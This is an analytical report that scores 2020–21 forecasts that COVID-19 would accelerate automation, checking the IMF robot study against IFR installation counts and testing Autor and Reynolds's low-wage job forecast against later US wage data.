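# Did COVID-19 Speed Up Automation? Scoring the Forecasts of 2020–21

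## What was predicted in 2020 and 2021, and how to score it

During the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, many economists, statistical agencies and consultancies predicted that it would speed up automation, the replacement of human work by machines and software. Most of them were writing about the United States, where 22.4 million jobs disappeared in March and April 2020 (Associated Press, *Do we need humans for that job?*, 2021). They commonly argued that machines do not fall ill, so firms would replace people with them, and many of the jobs lost in the lockdowns would not return. GZERO Media (2020) made the popular version of this argument in May of that year, saying that robots take no sick leave, need no protective equipment and do not sneeze on other robots.

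Forecasters soon attached numbers, dates or sectors to the idea. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected robot use to rise, as it had after earlier epidemics. David Autor and Elisabeth Reynolds of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in The Hamilton Project's *The nature of work after the COVID crisis* (2020), projected "forced automation" and too few low-wage jobs. Ding and Saenz Molina of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, in *"Forced Automation" by COVID-19?* (2020), warned that jobs machines could do might be lost permanently. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected employment in 2029 under pandemic scenarios, and the World Economic Forum expected machines to displace 85 million jobs by 2025. The consultancy McKinsey said firms' adoption of technology had jumped ahead by several years. Others forecast that working from home would outlast the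 virus, or that artificial intelligence (AI) would spread faster because of it.

### Why a pandemic might bring in machines

These forecasts relied on four mechanisms. The one most directly tied to the virus was infection risk. Replacing a meatpacking worker with a cutting machine removes the risk that the worker will catch the disease and pass it on, after which the plant may have to close. Ding and Saenz Molina expected this motive to be strongest in jobs that people cannot do from home or that carry a high risk of transmission. One of their examples was the Pennsylvania Turnpike, a toll road whose operator went cashless in response to the virus and decided in June 2020 to lay off 500 toll collectors permanently.

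An older argument, which did not depend on the virus, was that firms can restructure more cheaply in a recession. *The robots are ready as the COVID-19 recession spreads*, a March 2020 commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, explained that revenues fall quickly in a slump and wages do not, so each worker becomes more expensive relative to what the firm earns. Rebuilding a production line also costs less when there are few orders to fill, and a firm that has already laid people off does not have to do so again to install a machine. Ethan Pollack of the Aspen Institute, another think tank, added in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that borrowing is cheaper in recessions and that a company can blame the economy for cuts that really come from automation.

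Uncertainty about future shutdowns is harder to reason about, because it pulls both ways. Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Can Pandemic-Induced Job Uncertainty Stimulate Automation?*, put it into a mathematical model of the US economy. In the model a firm with an unfilled job faces a random cost $x$ of automating it. A robot in that job would be worth $J^a$ to the firm, and the vacancy, if left open, is worth $J^v$. The firm adopts the robot when the cost is no higher than the threshold

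$$x^* = J^a - J^v,$$

so the probability that it automates the job is $G(x^*)$, the chance that a random cost falls under that line. Now let people fear another wave of closures. Households save more and spend less, which lowers the value of investing in anything, robots included. But the fear concerns what workers will be able to produce, and "robots do not get sick", so firms also have a reason to shift from workers towards robots. Leduc and Liu fitted their model to US data from 1985 to 2018, and with those parameters the shift towards robots outweighed the loss of demand.

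People quoted that result too broadly. When Leduc and Liu modeled a fall in workers' productivity, instead of uncertainty about it, the recession was deep enough to make firms automate less. The pandemic brought both kinds of shock, so the direction of the total effect in the model depends on which was larger, which has to be measured. Automation in the model also makes vacancies more valuable, so firms create more of them, which offsets part of the job loss.

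By 2021 the usual explanation for faster automation had changed from mass unemployment to a labour shortage. American employers posted a record 10.1 million openings in June, and many could not fill them. The owner of an Arby's fast-food restaurant in California, who had installed an AI voice to take drive-through orders, told the Associated Press that "it doesn't get corona". By October a columnist in the Taipei Times (2021) wrote that there could be "no doubt" that the pandemic and the shortage of workers were accelerating the move towards AI and robotics.

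This is in tension with the recession argument, which depends on idle workers and weak demand. Both can hold at different times, one in a slump and the other in the boom that follows. But a forecaster who accepts both has a reason to expect more robots in any labour market, so no change in employment or wages can count against the forecast.

### The evidence from earlier recessions

The forecasters relied on two pieces of research, both about the United States. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu had sorted occupations into routine and non-routine ones and followed employment in each through the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2007–09. Routine occupations are those whose tasks follow set procedures, such as clerical work or assembly. They had been shrinking for decades, and Jaimovich and Siu showed that 88% of the loss since the mid-1980s came within a twelve-month window of a recession. Employment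 in these occupations did not recover afterwards, which is why economists speak of "jobless recoveries".

In 2020, Brookings researchers reported that 88% of the job loss in three recessions took place in routine occupations, and Axios' *Coronavirus speeds the way for robots in the workplace* (2020) repeated this a month later. This reverses the original finding, which was that 88% of the loss of routine jobs took place in recessions. That figure doesn't show what share of the jobs lost in any one recession were routine, and it doesn't separate losses caused by machines from losses with other causes, such as production moving abroad.

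Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, came closer to watching firms restructure. They had nearly 100 million online job advertisements, from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, covering 381 metropolitan areas. Over that period the share of ads that asked for some level of education rose from 34% to 57%, but this could reflect changes in who advertised online, so Hershbein and Kahn set the national rise aside and compared places with one another. For each area $m$ they worked out how badly the Great Recession of 2007–09 ought to have hit it, given its mix of industries:

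$$\text{shock}_m = \Delta\hat{E}_{m,2009} - \Delta\hat{E}_{m,2006}, \qquad \Delta\hat{E}_{m,t} = \sum_k \varphi_{m,k}\,(\ln E_{k,t} - \ln E_{k,t-1}).$$

Here $\varphi_{m,k}$ is the share of the area's jobs that industry $k$ provided in 2004–05, and $E_{k,t}$ is national employment in that industry in year $t$. An area with many construction workers gets a large shock because construction collapsed nationally, whatever its own firms did. The formula is meant to keep local factors, such as a sudden influx of people, out of the measure.

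They then compared hard-hit areas (the 90th percentile of the shock) with lightly hit ones (the 10th). Relative to 2007, ads in the hard-hit areas became about 5 percentage points, or 16%, more likely to ask for education and experience. Most of the gap remained in 2015, after unemployment in the two groups had converged. Firms in hard-hit areas also adopted more personal computers, and the firms that invested more were the ones that raised their requirements.

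These findings only partly support the prediction of 2020. In the hard-hit areas, factory and other routine manual jobs suffered lasting losses, but employment in office and sales jobs held up relative to other areas, while their pay rose modestly and their skill requirements increased. Part of the rise in requirements may also have come from employers being choosy when many people wanted work. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020) estimate in *Upskilling* that this accounted for 18% to 25% of the rise from 2007 to 2010. That is a minority share, and employers' choosiness doesn't easily explain a gap that lasted to 2015. The larger worry is whether findings from one crisis apply to another. Hershbein and Kahn studied computers and job requirements after a long slump in demand, whereas the forecasters of 2020 applied the findings to robots, restaurants and a recession that lasted two months.

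### Who doubted it

In August 2020, The Economist's *The fear of robots displacing workers has returned* accepted that factories and warehouses would probably automate faster, but expected no mass unemployment from robots. It reasoned that a weak labour market leaves many people willing to work for low pay, which makes machines a worse buy. American slaughterhouses, for example, hire from a big pool of low-wage workers and were far less automated than those in parts of northern Europe. Bars, restaurants and hair salons were especially vulnerable to the virus, but robots could do little of their work. The newspaper said it would change its mind if labour became scarce and expensive.

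The Economist's *Is the pandemic accelerating automation?* (2021) returned to the question after labour had become scarce. Had the old decline continued, routine jobs would have made up 40.9% of American employment in May 2021. The actual share was 41.4%, or roughly a million more routine jobs than expected. American imports of industrial robots had fallen by 3% in 2020, and travel bans made machinery harder to install. In Australia, however, the share of workers in occupations that seemed automatable fell from 57% in 2019 to 55%, apparently faster than before, though unemployment there was nearly back to its old level. This evidence was early, as fourteen months is a short time to order, install and learn to use a machine. Still, the article compared an outcome with what would have happened anyway, which few of the people it disagreed with had done.

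### From a loose claim to a score

Many predictions are too vague to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that they were often worded too imprecisely to judge. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. Dan Luu ran into the same problem with John Naisbitt's predictions when he graded those published by well-known futurists.

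Some of the automation forecasts are hard to score. In *The pandemic is accelerating the rise of the robots*, written for the consultancy Oxford Economics, Tinsley (2021) said that industrial robots could displace 20 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and that the pandemic had accelerated the trend. The 20 million came from a 2019 report, written before the virus appeared, and Tinsley did not estimate the size of the acceleration. Even a forecast with a number can be hard to score. *Will Covid accelerate productivity growth?*, a column in The Business Standard, said that the pandemic could raise robot adoption in rich countries by 76%, but also that uncertainty could deter the investment.

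Scoring such a claim requires first fixing the quantity, the date and the source of the data. In May 2020, *COVID-19 Is Also a Reallocation Shock*, by Barrero, Bloom and Davis, estimated that 42% of recent layoffs would be permanent; the published version changed this to one-third or more. "Permanent" meant that the worker would not return to the old job at the previous employer. A laid-off waiter who moves to the restaurant next door therefore counts as a permanent loss, even though no job has been automated and the number of waiters is the same. The date matters too. BLS grades its own ten-year projections but never graded those for 2010–2020, because the pandemic had distorted the data for the final year.

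The next step is to choose a naive forecast, a simple benchmark that a real forecast must beat to show skill. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* (2026) describes several. One extends a straight line through the previous ten years of an industry's employment, and another assumes that every occupation keeps its present share of all jobs. The bureau expects its own, more elaborate model to beat these for most variables. The 40.9% in The Economist's comparison was a straight-line forecast. The choice of benchmark matters because routine work was already declining, so a forecast that its share would fall would beat "no change" without showing anything about the pandemic's effect.

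If the pandemic sped something up, the series should also show a trend break, a lasting change in how fast it rises or falls. Even a break in 2020 can have more than one cause. Ding and Saenz Molina noted that their own results might arise because lockdowns hit restaurants, hotels and shops hardest, and these happen to employ many people whose work machines could do. Judging cause therefore takes a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the pandemic. An analyst can make one by extending the old trend, or by comparing places, firms or occupations that the virus hit hard with similar ones that it hardly touched.

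Each forecast can then receive three marks, for outcome (whether the predicted thing happened), timing (whether it happened when predicted) and cause (whether the pandemic caused it). Each mark is "held", "partly held", "failed" or "cannot be scored".

Suppose a consultant had predicted in May 2020 that fear of infection would put check-in kiosks in 30% of a country's hotels by the end of 2022. Suppose also that the share at the end of each year was 10% in 2017, 14% in 2018, 18% in 2019, 19% in 2020, 23% in 2021, 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023. The forecast was right about the outcome, and a press release in 2023 could have called it correct on that basis. The timing was partly right, because the share passed 30% a year late. The predicted cause was wrong, because the share was already rising by four points a year before the pandemic and would have reached 30% by the end of 2022 at that rate.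 The pandemic seems to have delayed the kiosks by a year.

Pull-forward makes a forecast's timing hard to score. It happens when firms invest earlier than planned and then invest less afterward, so that the long-run level does not change. Suppose a manufacturer that planned to buy 100 robots a year instead buys 140 in 2021 and 60 in 2022. Its installations, the robots newly put to work in a year, are 40% higher in 2021, which looks like a surge if the count stops there. But by the end of 2022 its operational stock, all the robots in use, is where it would have been anyway. A rebound can also look like a surge, even when firms haven't sped up their plans. The Associated Press supported its story of an automation boom with a 26% rise in business investment in equipment since the second quarter of 2020, but many firms had put off whatever investment they could during that quarter's lockdowns.

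## The IMF study's forecast of more robots, against installation counts

Robots are easier to count than most kinds of automation because an industry body collects shipment figures from nearly all robot makers. In *Pandemics and Automation*, Saadi Sedik and Yoo (2021) used those counts to see what happened after four earlier epidemics: SARS in 2003, H1N1 swine flu in 2009, MERS in 2012 and Ebola in 2014. They found that industries installed more robots in the following years, and concluded that fears of a rise of the robots after COVID-19 "seem justified".

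### What the study measured

The industry body is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Saadi Sedik and Yoo combined its counts of industrial robots, the programmable arms and similar machines of factory production, with employment figures for 18 industries in 40 countries. They looked at epidemics between 2000 and 2014 and followed installations up to 2018. For each number of years $k$ after an epidemic, from zero to four, they estimated

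$$R_{i,c,t+k} = \beta_k D_{c,t} + \theta_k X_{i,c,t} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{i,c,t+k}.$$

Here $R$ is the number of robots that industry $i$ in country $c$ installed from year $t$ to year $t+k$, for every 1,000 people it employed in year $t$. $D$ equals 1 if the World Health Organization declared an epidemic for that country in that year, and 0 otherwise. $X$ contains the values of both variables for the previous three years. The controls remove fixed differences between countries and between industries, differences between five-year periods, and the effect of world economic growth. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the number of extra robots per 1,000 employees associated with an epidemic.

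The estimate is practically zero in the year of the epidemic, then 0.12 after one year, 0.36 after two, 0.65 after three and 0.68 after four. It is statistically distinguishable from zero only from the second year on. The average industry in the data installed 0.8 robots per 1,000 workers a year, or about 4 over five years, so 0.68 is an increase of roughly a sixth. Saadi Sedik and Yoo also estimated the effect in percentages and found about 20% more robots after four years.

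Severe epidemics had the largest effects. Four years after an epidemic with many confirmed cases, industries had installed about 1.5 extra robots per 1,000 workers. The estimates for mild epidemics were negative and very imprecise.

Saadi Sedik and Yoo gave no numerical forecast for COVID-19, but their estimates imply a fairly definite one. The pandemic would have little effect on robot installations in 2020 and 2021, but the effect would then grow, and by 2024 factories would have installed roughly a fifth more robots than they otherwise would have.

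Four epidemics are thin evidence for this, and one of them, H1N1 swine flu, supplies 392 of the 706 observations in which an industry faced an epidemic. H1N1 reached 37 of the 40 countries in the same year, which leaves few unaffected countries for comparison. It also coincided with the global financial crisis. World robot installations were about 115,000 a year from 2005 to 2008, according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019). They fell to 60,000 in 2009, recovered to 120,000 in 2010 and kept rising as car makers rebuilt their plants. Factories would have bought many more robots in the four years after 2009 even without swine flu.

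Saadi Sedik and Yoo were aware of this. When they left H1N1 out, the estimates stayed about the same size but became less precise, and a separate control for recessions changed little. But the remaining cases are odd. They count six western European countries as affected by SARS, but not China, where the disease broke out. The four countries they count as affected by Ebola are Spain, Italy, Britain and the United States. Few people in these countries caught either disease, so it is hard to see why the outbreaks would have led factories there to buy robots. The years after MERS and Ebola also had the fastest growth on record in robot installations, which rose by 19% a year worldwide from 2013 to 2018. Several of the affected countries, such as Germany, South Korea and the United States, buy a lot of robots anyway, so the boom could easily look like an effect of the epidemics.

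### The counts from 2012 to 2025

The table below shows robots installed each year, in thousands. It uses the IFR's first published totals where possible. The totals for 2012–14, 2016 and 2017 are sums of regional figures, which fall a few thousand short of the world total. Some national figures are calculated from growth rates the IFR gave. The "old trend" is a straight line through the world counts for 2012 to 2019, rising by 40,000 robots a year.

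| Year | World | Old trend | China | Outside China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 154 | | | | |
| 2013 | 172 | | | | |
| 2014 | 213 | | 57 | 156 | 26.3 |
| 2015 | 254 | | | | |
| 2016 | 297 | | | | |
| 2017 | 393 | | 156 | 237 | 33.1 |
| 2018 | 422 | | 154 | 268 | 40.4 |
| 2019 | 373 | | 140 | 233 | 33.3 |
| 2020 | 384 | 465 | 168 | 216 | 30.7 |
| 2021 | 517 | 505 | 268 | 249 | 35.0 |
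| 2022 | 553 | 545 | 290 | 263 | 39.6 |
| 2023 | 541 | 585 | under 279 | over 263 | 37.6 |
| 2024 | 542 | 625 | 295 | 247 | 34.2 |
| 2025 | 603 | 665 | 354 | 249 | 38.5 |

Robot installations held up in 2020 only because China's purchases grew by 20% while most large markets shrank. Installations then jumped to 517,385 in 2021. Müller (2022), in *Executive Summary World Robotics 2022 Industrial Robots*, put the rise at 31% and described the pandemic as a "digitalization booster". However, installations were only 2% above the pre-pandemic trend in 2021 and 1% above it in 2022.

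Installations then slipped to 541,302 in 2023 and were almost unchanged at 542,076 in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). The old trend would have put them at 625,000 in 2024. Popa's *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (2026) reports a record 603,000 installations in 2025, still 9% below the trend. From 2020 to 2024, factories installed 7% fewer robots than the trend would have given.

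A straight line is a fairly easy benchmark to beat. The IFR later revised its 2019 count upwards, to about 389,000, which would raise the line. Compound growth at the average 2012–19 rate would have brought installations to about 700,000 by 2024.

The objection to the trend line is that growth had already stopped before the virus. Installations fell by 12% in 2019, when trade tensions and weak demand hit the car and electronics industries, and the slump might have lasted. But if the pandemic had added 20% to world installations from 2020 to 2024, factories would have installed only about 423,000 robots a year without it. Installations would have stayed at their 2018 level for five years, after more than tripling over the previous decade.

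The operational stock shows no break either. It grew by 15% in 2018, 12% in 2019, 10% in 2020 and 15% in 2021. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports growth of 9% a year in 2024 and 2025, to 5 million robots at the end of 2025.

### The industry's own outlooks

The IFR represents robot makers, who have reason to welcome talk of a boom, but its early outlooks were too low. In September 2020 its president, Milton Guerry, expected a recovery in 2021 but thought it "may take until 2022 or 2023" to return to the pre-crisis level, according to IFR's *Record 2.7 Million Robots Work In Factories Around The Globe* (2020). Worldwide installations passed the 2019 level in 2020 and the 2018 record in 2021.

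The errors below are the forecast's distance from the count, as a percentage of the count.

| Outlook published | Target year | Forecast | Count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2022 | 583,520 | 553,052 | +6% |
| September 2020 | return to pre-crisis level | 2022 or 2023 | 2020 or 2021 | one to three years late |
| October 2021 | 2021 | 435,000 | 517,385 | −16% |
| October 2021 | 2024 | 500,000 | 542,076 | −8% |
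| 2022 | 2022 | almost 570,000 | 553,052 | +3% |
| 2022 | 2023 | 600,000 | 541,302 | +11% |
| 2022 | 2025 | near 700,000 | 603,000 | +16% |

The forecast for 2021 was 16% too low, although IFR (2021) published it with two months of the year left. Most of the error came from Asia, where the IFR expected a little over 300,000 robots and factories installed 381,000. The forecast for North America was only 4% too low. The IFR also expected worldwide installations to reach 500,000 a year in 2024, but they reached that level in 2021.

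A year later the IFR made the opposite mistake. It expected the catch-up to fade but growth to continue from the new, higher level, and its errors were larger for later years. Assuming that installations would stay at their 2021 level would have produced errors of 6%, 4% and 14% for the three target years, slightly smaller on average than the IFR's. After two flat years the IFR turned cautious again. Its *Foreword WR 2024 Industrial Robots* (2024) forecast 601,600 installations by 2027, but factories installed more than that in 2025. These outlooks mostly followed the latest turn in the market, so an optimistic or pessimistic one is weak evidence about the pandemic's effect.

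The 2019 outlook was more accurate than most of the others. It assumed no pandemic, and its forecast for 2022, the best year of the recovery, was 6% too high.

### China and everywhere else

All of the growth in yearly robot installations between 2018 and 2025 came from China, where they rose by 200,000 while the world total rose by 181,000. China's share of new robots went from 36% in 2018 to 54% in 2024 and 59% in 2025. Factories outside China installed 268,000 robots in 2018 and 249,000 in 2025, a fall of 7%.

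Installations outside China grew from 156,000 in 2014 to 268,000 in 2018. Growth stopped in 2019, before the pandemic, and has not resumed. Installations in the best years since, 2022 and 2023, roughly matched the 2018 peak. The IMF estimate of 20% could hold outside China only if factories there would have installed about 206,000 robots a year without the pandemic, nearly a quarter below the 2018 level. Such a deep, long slump is possible, but nothing in the figures before 2020 pointed to one.

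China's robot installations rose by 51% in 2021. A straight line through the 2014 and 2018 counts gives 227,000 for 2021, when the actual count was 268,000. For 2024 it gives 300,000, and the actual count was 295,000. So much of the 2021 jump looks like companies installing robots earlier than they otherwise would have. Another 20% rise in 2025 complicates that explanation, but it came five years after the virus and in a different economy, so it's hard to attribute to the 2020 lockdowns.

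### The United States as a test of pull-forward

The United States is the best place outside China to look for an effect, since the virus hit it hard and its employers complained of labour shortages. In one early sign, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the North American trade body, counted a record 29,000 robot orders in the first nine months of 2021, 37% more than in the same period of 2020. The figure circulated widely, including in the World Economic Forum's *Robot workers are being hired at record rates in US companies*. A3's president, Jeff Burnstein, attributed the increase to the labour shortage, saying "Businesses just can't find the people they need".

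Orders count robots before they are installed, and 2020 was a weak year to compare with. American installations rose by only 14% in 2021. They reached 39,576 in 2022, fell for two years to 34,200 in 2024, and recovered to almost 38,500 in 2025. Control Design's *Global industrial robot installations surge to record high* (2023) had presented the 2022 figure as part of a continuing acceleration. No year since 2018 has matched that year's 40,373 installations. The average for 2021–25 was about 37,000 a year, almost exactly the average of 2018 and 2019.

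The total stock of robots in American factories is consistent with this. It grew by 6% a year from 2015 to 2020 and at the same rate from 2019 to 2024, rising in the second period from 293,200 to 393,700, the figure in IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). American firms seem to have postponed purchases in 2020, made them in 2021 and 2022, and then gone back to the usual ups and downs.

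In Britain, a tax rule more clearly led firms to buy robots early. A generous deduction for investment in machinery ran until early 2023. British factories installed a record 3,800 robots that year and 2,500 the next, a 35% drop. The IFR called the 2023 peak a one-off.

### Robots outside the factory

Saadi Sedik and Yoo left out service robots because the data on them were sparse. These robots, which do work outside production such as transport, cleaning or delivery, were the ones people pictured in 2020. A survey that year found 195 pandemic deployments of social robots, machines designed to interact with people. More than fifty new companies entered cleaning and disinfection because of the virus, according to IFR's *Press Conference World Robotics 2021* (2021). These counts show that people tried the machines, but not how many would have done so without the pandemic or how many kept them.

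The sales figures for professional service robots, those for commercial use, are shaky. IFR (2020) put sales at 173,000 in 2019 and forecast 240,000 for 2020 and 537,000 for 2023. A year later, IFR reported sales of 131,800 for 2020 and called that a 41% rise, which implies about 93,000 in 2019. Both 2019 figures can be right only if the second count covered fewer sellers. The forecast of 38% growth in 2020 was therefore close to the reported 41%.

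The IFR's longer forecast was too high. By its latest count, almost 250,000 robots were sold in 2025, less than half the number it had expected for 2023. Sales have grown about 14% a year since 2020, against a forecast of 31% a year up to 2023. The leading use is transport and logistics, with 117,000 of the robots sold in 2025. Logistics was already driving growth before the pandemic.

### Why robots sold well in 2021

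World robot installations rose by about 125,000 in 2021. According to Müller's industry figures, the car industry accounted for about 35,000 of the increase and electronics for about 27,000, together about half.

Car makers were mostly catching up in 2021. They installed 119,405 robots that year, still fewer than the 125,581 in 2018. They had stopped or postponed major investments in 2020, when supply chains broke down and world vehicle production fell by 16%. The pandemic delayed these purchases but did not cause them.

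Electronics offers stronger evidence that the pandemic increased robot installations. Demand for consumer electronics soared during the lockdowns, factories ran short of capacity, and the industry installed a record 136,670 robots. The pandemic probably led to some of these sales, but by raising demand for a product that factories already made with robots. Fear of infection and restructuring in a recession, the two reasons the IMF economists gave the public for their forecast, played little part.

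If infection risk had been a strong motive for installing robots, the effect should have been visible in food factories, including meatpacking plants. The food industry installed about 11,000 robots worldwide in 2019, 12,000 in 2020 and 15,000 in 2021, but the 2021 figure was only 3% of all robots installed that year. The British food industry almost doubled its purchases in 2020, to 304 robots, which the IFR attributed to a shortage of foreign workers after Brexit and under the travel restrictions.

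In China, the main rival explanation is policy. Jane Heffner, the IFR's president, credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose from 29% in 2019 to 57% in 2024. Heffner represents the industry, and nobody has measured how many robots the strategy added, but its timing fits better than the pandemic's. China was already the world's largest buyer of robots in 2013, and its growth in 2025, long after its factories had reopened, came from car makers (up 38%) and the metal and machinery industry (up 44%).

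### The marks

The forecast was partly right. Robot installations reached new records, but they fell short of the earlier trend and did not grow outside China.

The forecast's timing was wrong. In the IMF estimates, almost all of the gain comes in the second to fourth years after an epidemic. Worldwide robot installations instead jumped in the first year after the outbreak, and by the third and fourth years they were 8% and 13% below the old trend.

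The study's claim that the pandemic would cause an increase in robots also failed, though this is less certain. COVID-19 reached every country, so there is no unaffected group to compare with, the same difficulty that Saadi Sedik and Yoo faced with H1N1. The pandemic could still have raised installations if a slump would otherwise have continued. But its visible effects were a delay in car makers' orders and a boom in electronics, and neither left installations outside China higher than before. National totals could also miss gains in particular firms, which would appear only in firm-level records, such as those on German firms' investment in production equipment.

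## Autor and Reynolds's forecast of too few low-wage jobs

Most low-paid Americans work in places like kitchens, hotels and shops, so counts of factory robots provide little information about them. David Autor and Elisabeth Reynolds wrote about these workers in an essay that The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at Brookings, published on 16 July 2020. They expected the pandemic to leave the United States with too few low-wage jobs, so people without degrees would compete harder for the remaining ones and earn less in them.

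The forecast reversed one that Autor and Reynolds had made less than a year earlier. In the autumn of 2019, they and their MIT colleague David Mindell had expected rich countries to have more job openings than workers over the next two decades. In such a "tight" labour market, employers have to compete for staff, which raises pay at the bottom and opens jobs to people with criminal records or disabilities. By July 2020, Autor and Reynolds no longer thought tight labour markets inevitable, and wrote that "certainly their return is some years off".

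### Four routes to fewer jobs

Their first forecast concerned telepresence, which means working or meeting from a distance. American employers expected the share of days worked from home to triple. Professionals who stopped commuting and travelling would also stop paying the people who clean their offices, cook their lunches and drive them to the airport. As Autor said on Aventine's podcast *The Future of Labor*, "When you go to the office, you drive a small economy." The Hamilton Project essay put these and similar services at one in four US jobs: 9.2% of employment in food preparation and serving, 8.5% in transportation, 3.0% in cleaning and grounds maintenance, and 4.6% in protective and personal services. Business travellers mattered especially because they pay full price for flights, hotels and restaurants.

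Autor and Reynolds thought it worse to have too few low-paid jobs than too many, because workers who lost these jobs would have no better ones to move to. Machines and foreign competition had been reducing the number of middle-paid office and factory jobs for decades.

Their second forecast, that city centres would become less dense, followed from the first. Since the 1990s, most of the job growth for city workers without degrees had come from services. If executives no longer needed to be downtown every day, there would be fewer of those jobs or they would move elsewhere, and workers would have to pay to follow the ones that moved.

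The third was that employment would concentrate in large firms. Small businesses had less cash and worse access to credit, so more of them would close and large firms would take their customers. Large firms pay a smaller part of their income to workers, so the labour share (the part of national income that goes to wages and benefits) would fall. In May 2020, Autor had already predicted a permanent drop of one or two percentage points, according to Quartz.

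The last was "automation forcing". Social distancing had made labour temporarily scarce, and firms had responded with fewer workers per store, cameras in place of security guards and more machinery in warehouses. Autor and Reynolds expected firms to keep these methods after the pandemic, so they predicted leaner staffing in shops, restaurants, car dealerships and meatpacking plants. They thought a glut of cheap labour might slow automation until the labour market tightened again.

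### The shortage that came instead

The first months of the pandemic looked much as Autor and Reynolds feared. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) calculated in *The Unexpected Compression* that the employment rate of Americans with no more than a high school education fell by 17% between January and May 2020, about twice the fall among college graduates. By mid-2022 the less educated group's employment rate had returned to its early-2020 level, and it later rose higher.

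Employers were short of workers well before that. Job openings reached a record in June 2021, eleven months after the essay, and by the spring of 2022 there were about two openings for every unemployed person. Unemployment fell to 3.4% in April 2023, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. The best naive forecast here was the one Autor and Reynolds wrote in 2019 and then abandoned.

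Autor publicly changed his mind in a September 2021 New York Times essay, "Good News: There's a Labor Shortage". He called the scarcity of workers "an opportunity, not a crisis", as quoted in *Good News*, a page from Blueprint Labs, the MIT research group he co-directs. He argued that the country had a problem with the quality of its jobs rather than their quantity. The blog Jabberwocking noted that he also admitted researchers did not know what had caused the shortage.

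His view of automation changed with it. In GBH's *Will the Future of Work Leave Workers Behind* (2021), he said that automation driven by a scarcity of labour almost always makes workers more productive and can lead to higher wages. The same discussion credited him with correctly predicting an "automation forcing event" in the service sector, but gave no count of machines or jobs. He had earlier forecast that automation would hurt workers, and now he expected it to help them. Evidence that firms were automating would fit both forecasts, so data on wages and employment are needed to tell which was right.

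### Why pay rose fastest at the bottom

In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor and his co-authors justify the word "unexpected" in the title by noting that he had wrongly predicted a slack labour market and stagnant pay for low-wage workers. "Compression" means a narrowing of the gap between high and low wages.

"The Unexpected Compression", a paper by David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of 60,000 American households, to follow hourly pay from January 2015 to June 2023. Pay at the 10th percentile, the level that a tenth of workers fall below, rose by 7.8% after inflation between January 2020 and June 2023. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th fell by 8.6 log points, a unit close to a percentage for small changes. That ratio had risen by 28.6 log points between 1979 and 2019, so about a third of the increase was reversed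 in three and a half years. The paper's estimate of that share changed as new data arrived, from about a quarter in an early version to nearly 40% in the November 2023 revision.

Much of the narrowing came from real wage losses among higher earners. Average real wages had jumped in spring 2020, largely because so many low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the figures. Over the next three years, the 10th percentile wage kept up with inflation, while the 90th fell about 8 percentage points behind it.

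One rival explanation was minimum wages, which many states had raised before the pandemic. From 2015 to 2019, low pay gained on the median only in states with a minimum above the federal one. After 2020 it gained in both groups of states, and slightly more in those that used the federal minimum. Another possible explanation was that the survey was reaching different people, but adjusting for age, education and similar traits made the narrowing slightly larger.

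Autor and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of workers climbing a job ladder. The rate at which people paid a wage $w$ leave their employer is

$$S(w) = \delta + \chi + \lambda_e\,(1 - F(w)).$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate at which people leave work altogether, and $\chi$ is the rate at which they move to another job regardless of its pay. Workers receive outside offers at the rate $\lambda_e$, and $F(w)$ is the share of offers that pay no more than $w$. Suppose offers reach 2% of workers each month. An employer whose pay beats only a tenth of offers then loses 1.8% of its staff a month to better-paying rivals, and one whose pay beats nine-tenths of them loses 0.2%. If offers double, the losses become 3.6% and 0.4%. A tight labour market therefore puts most of the pressure on the worst-paying employers, who must raise pay or lose staff.

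To test this, Autor, Dube and McGrew compared states using

$$\Delta \ln W_{s,t} = \beta\,\text{Tight}_{s,t-1} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{s,t},$$

where the left side is the growth of average pay in state $s$ over a half-year. "Tight" combines the state's unemployment rate, with its sign reversed, and the rate at which workers move straight from one employer to another. The controls remove lasting differences between states and shocks common to all of them, and the strictest version also adjusts for demographics, COVID-19 deaths and changes in the minimum wage. In 2021–23, a state that was one standard deviation tighter had pay growth 2.9 percentage points a year faster. The effect was 5.1 points in the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 2.2 points among everyone else, where it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

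Pay gains went to people who changed jobs. Autor, Dube and McGrew estimate that these gains account for all of the wage compression, and that most of the extra job changes were among workers under 40 without a college education. They are less certain that these workers had become more sensitive to pay when deciding whether to quit. The estimated sensitivity rose from 0.32 before the pandemic to 0.55 after it, but the difference could easily be chance.

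Low-wage jobs did become scarcer, but this was because employers were paying more for the same kinds of work, the opposite of the reason Autor and Reynolds gave. The share of workers earning less than two-thirds of their state's median wage fell from 23% to 19% in states that used the federal minimum wage, and from 24% to 21% in the others.

### Whether the gains lasted to 2026

The gains at the bottom stopped growing in 2025. The table shows pay growth after inflation at three points of the wage distribution. The first two columns show total growth, from *Dollars and Cents* (2026) by the Cleveland Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank. The last two show yearly rates from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns for higher wages.

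| Percentile | 2015 to 2020 | 2020 to Q3 2025 | 2019–24, per year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 14.0% | 9.7% | 2.4% | −0.3% |
| 50th | 9.5% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
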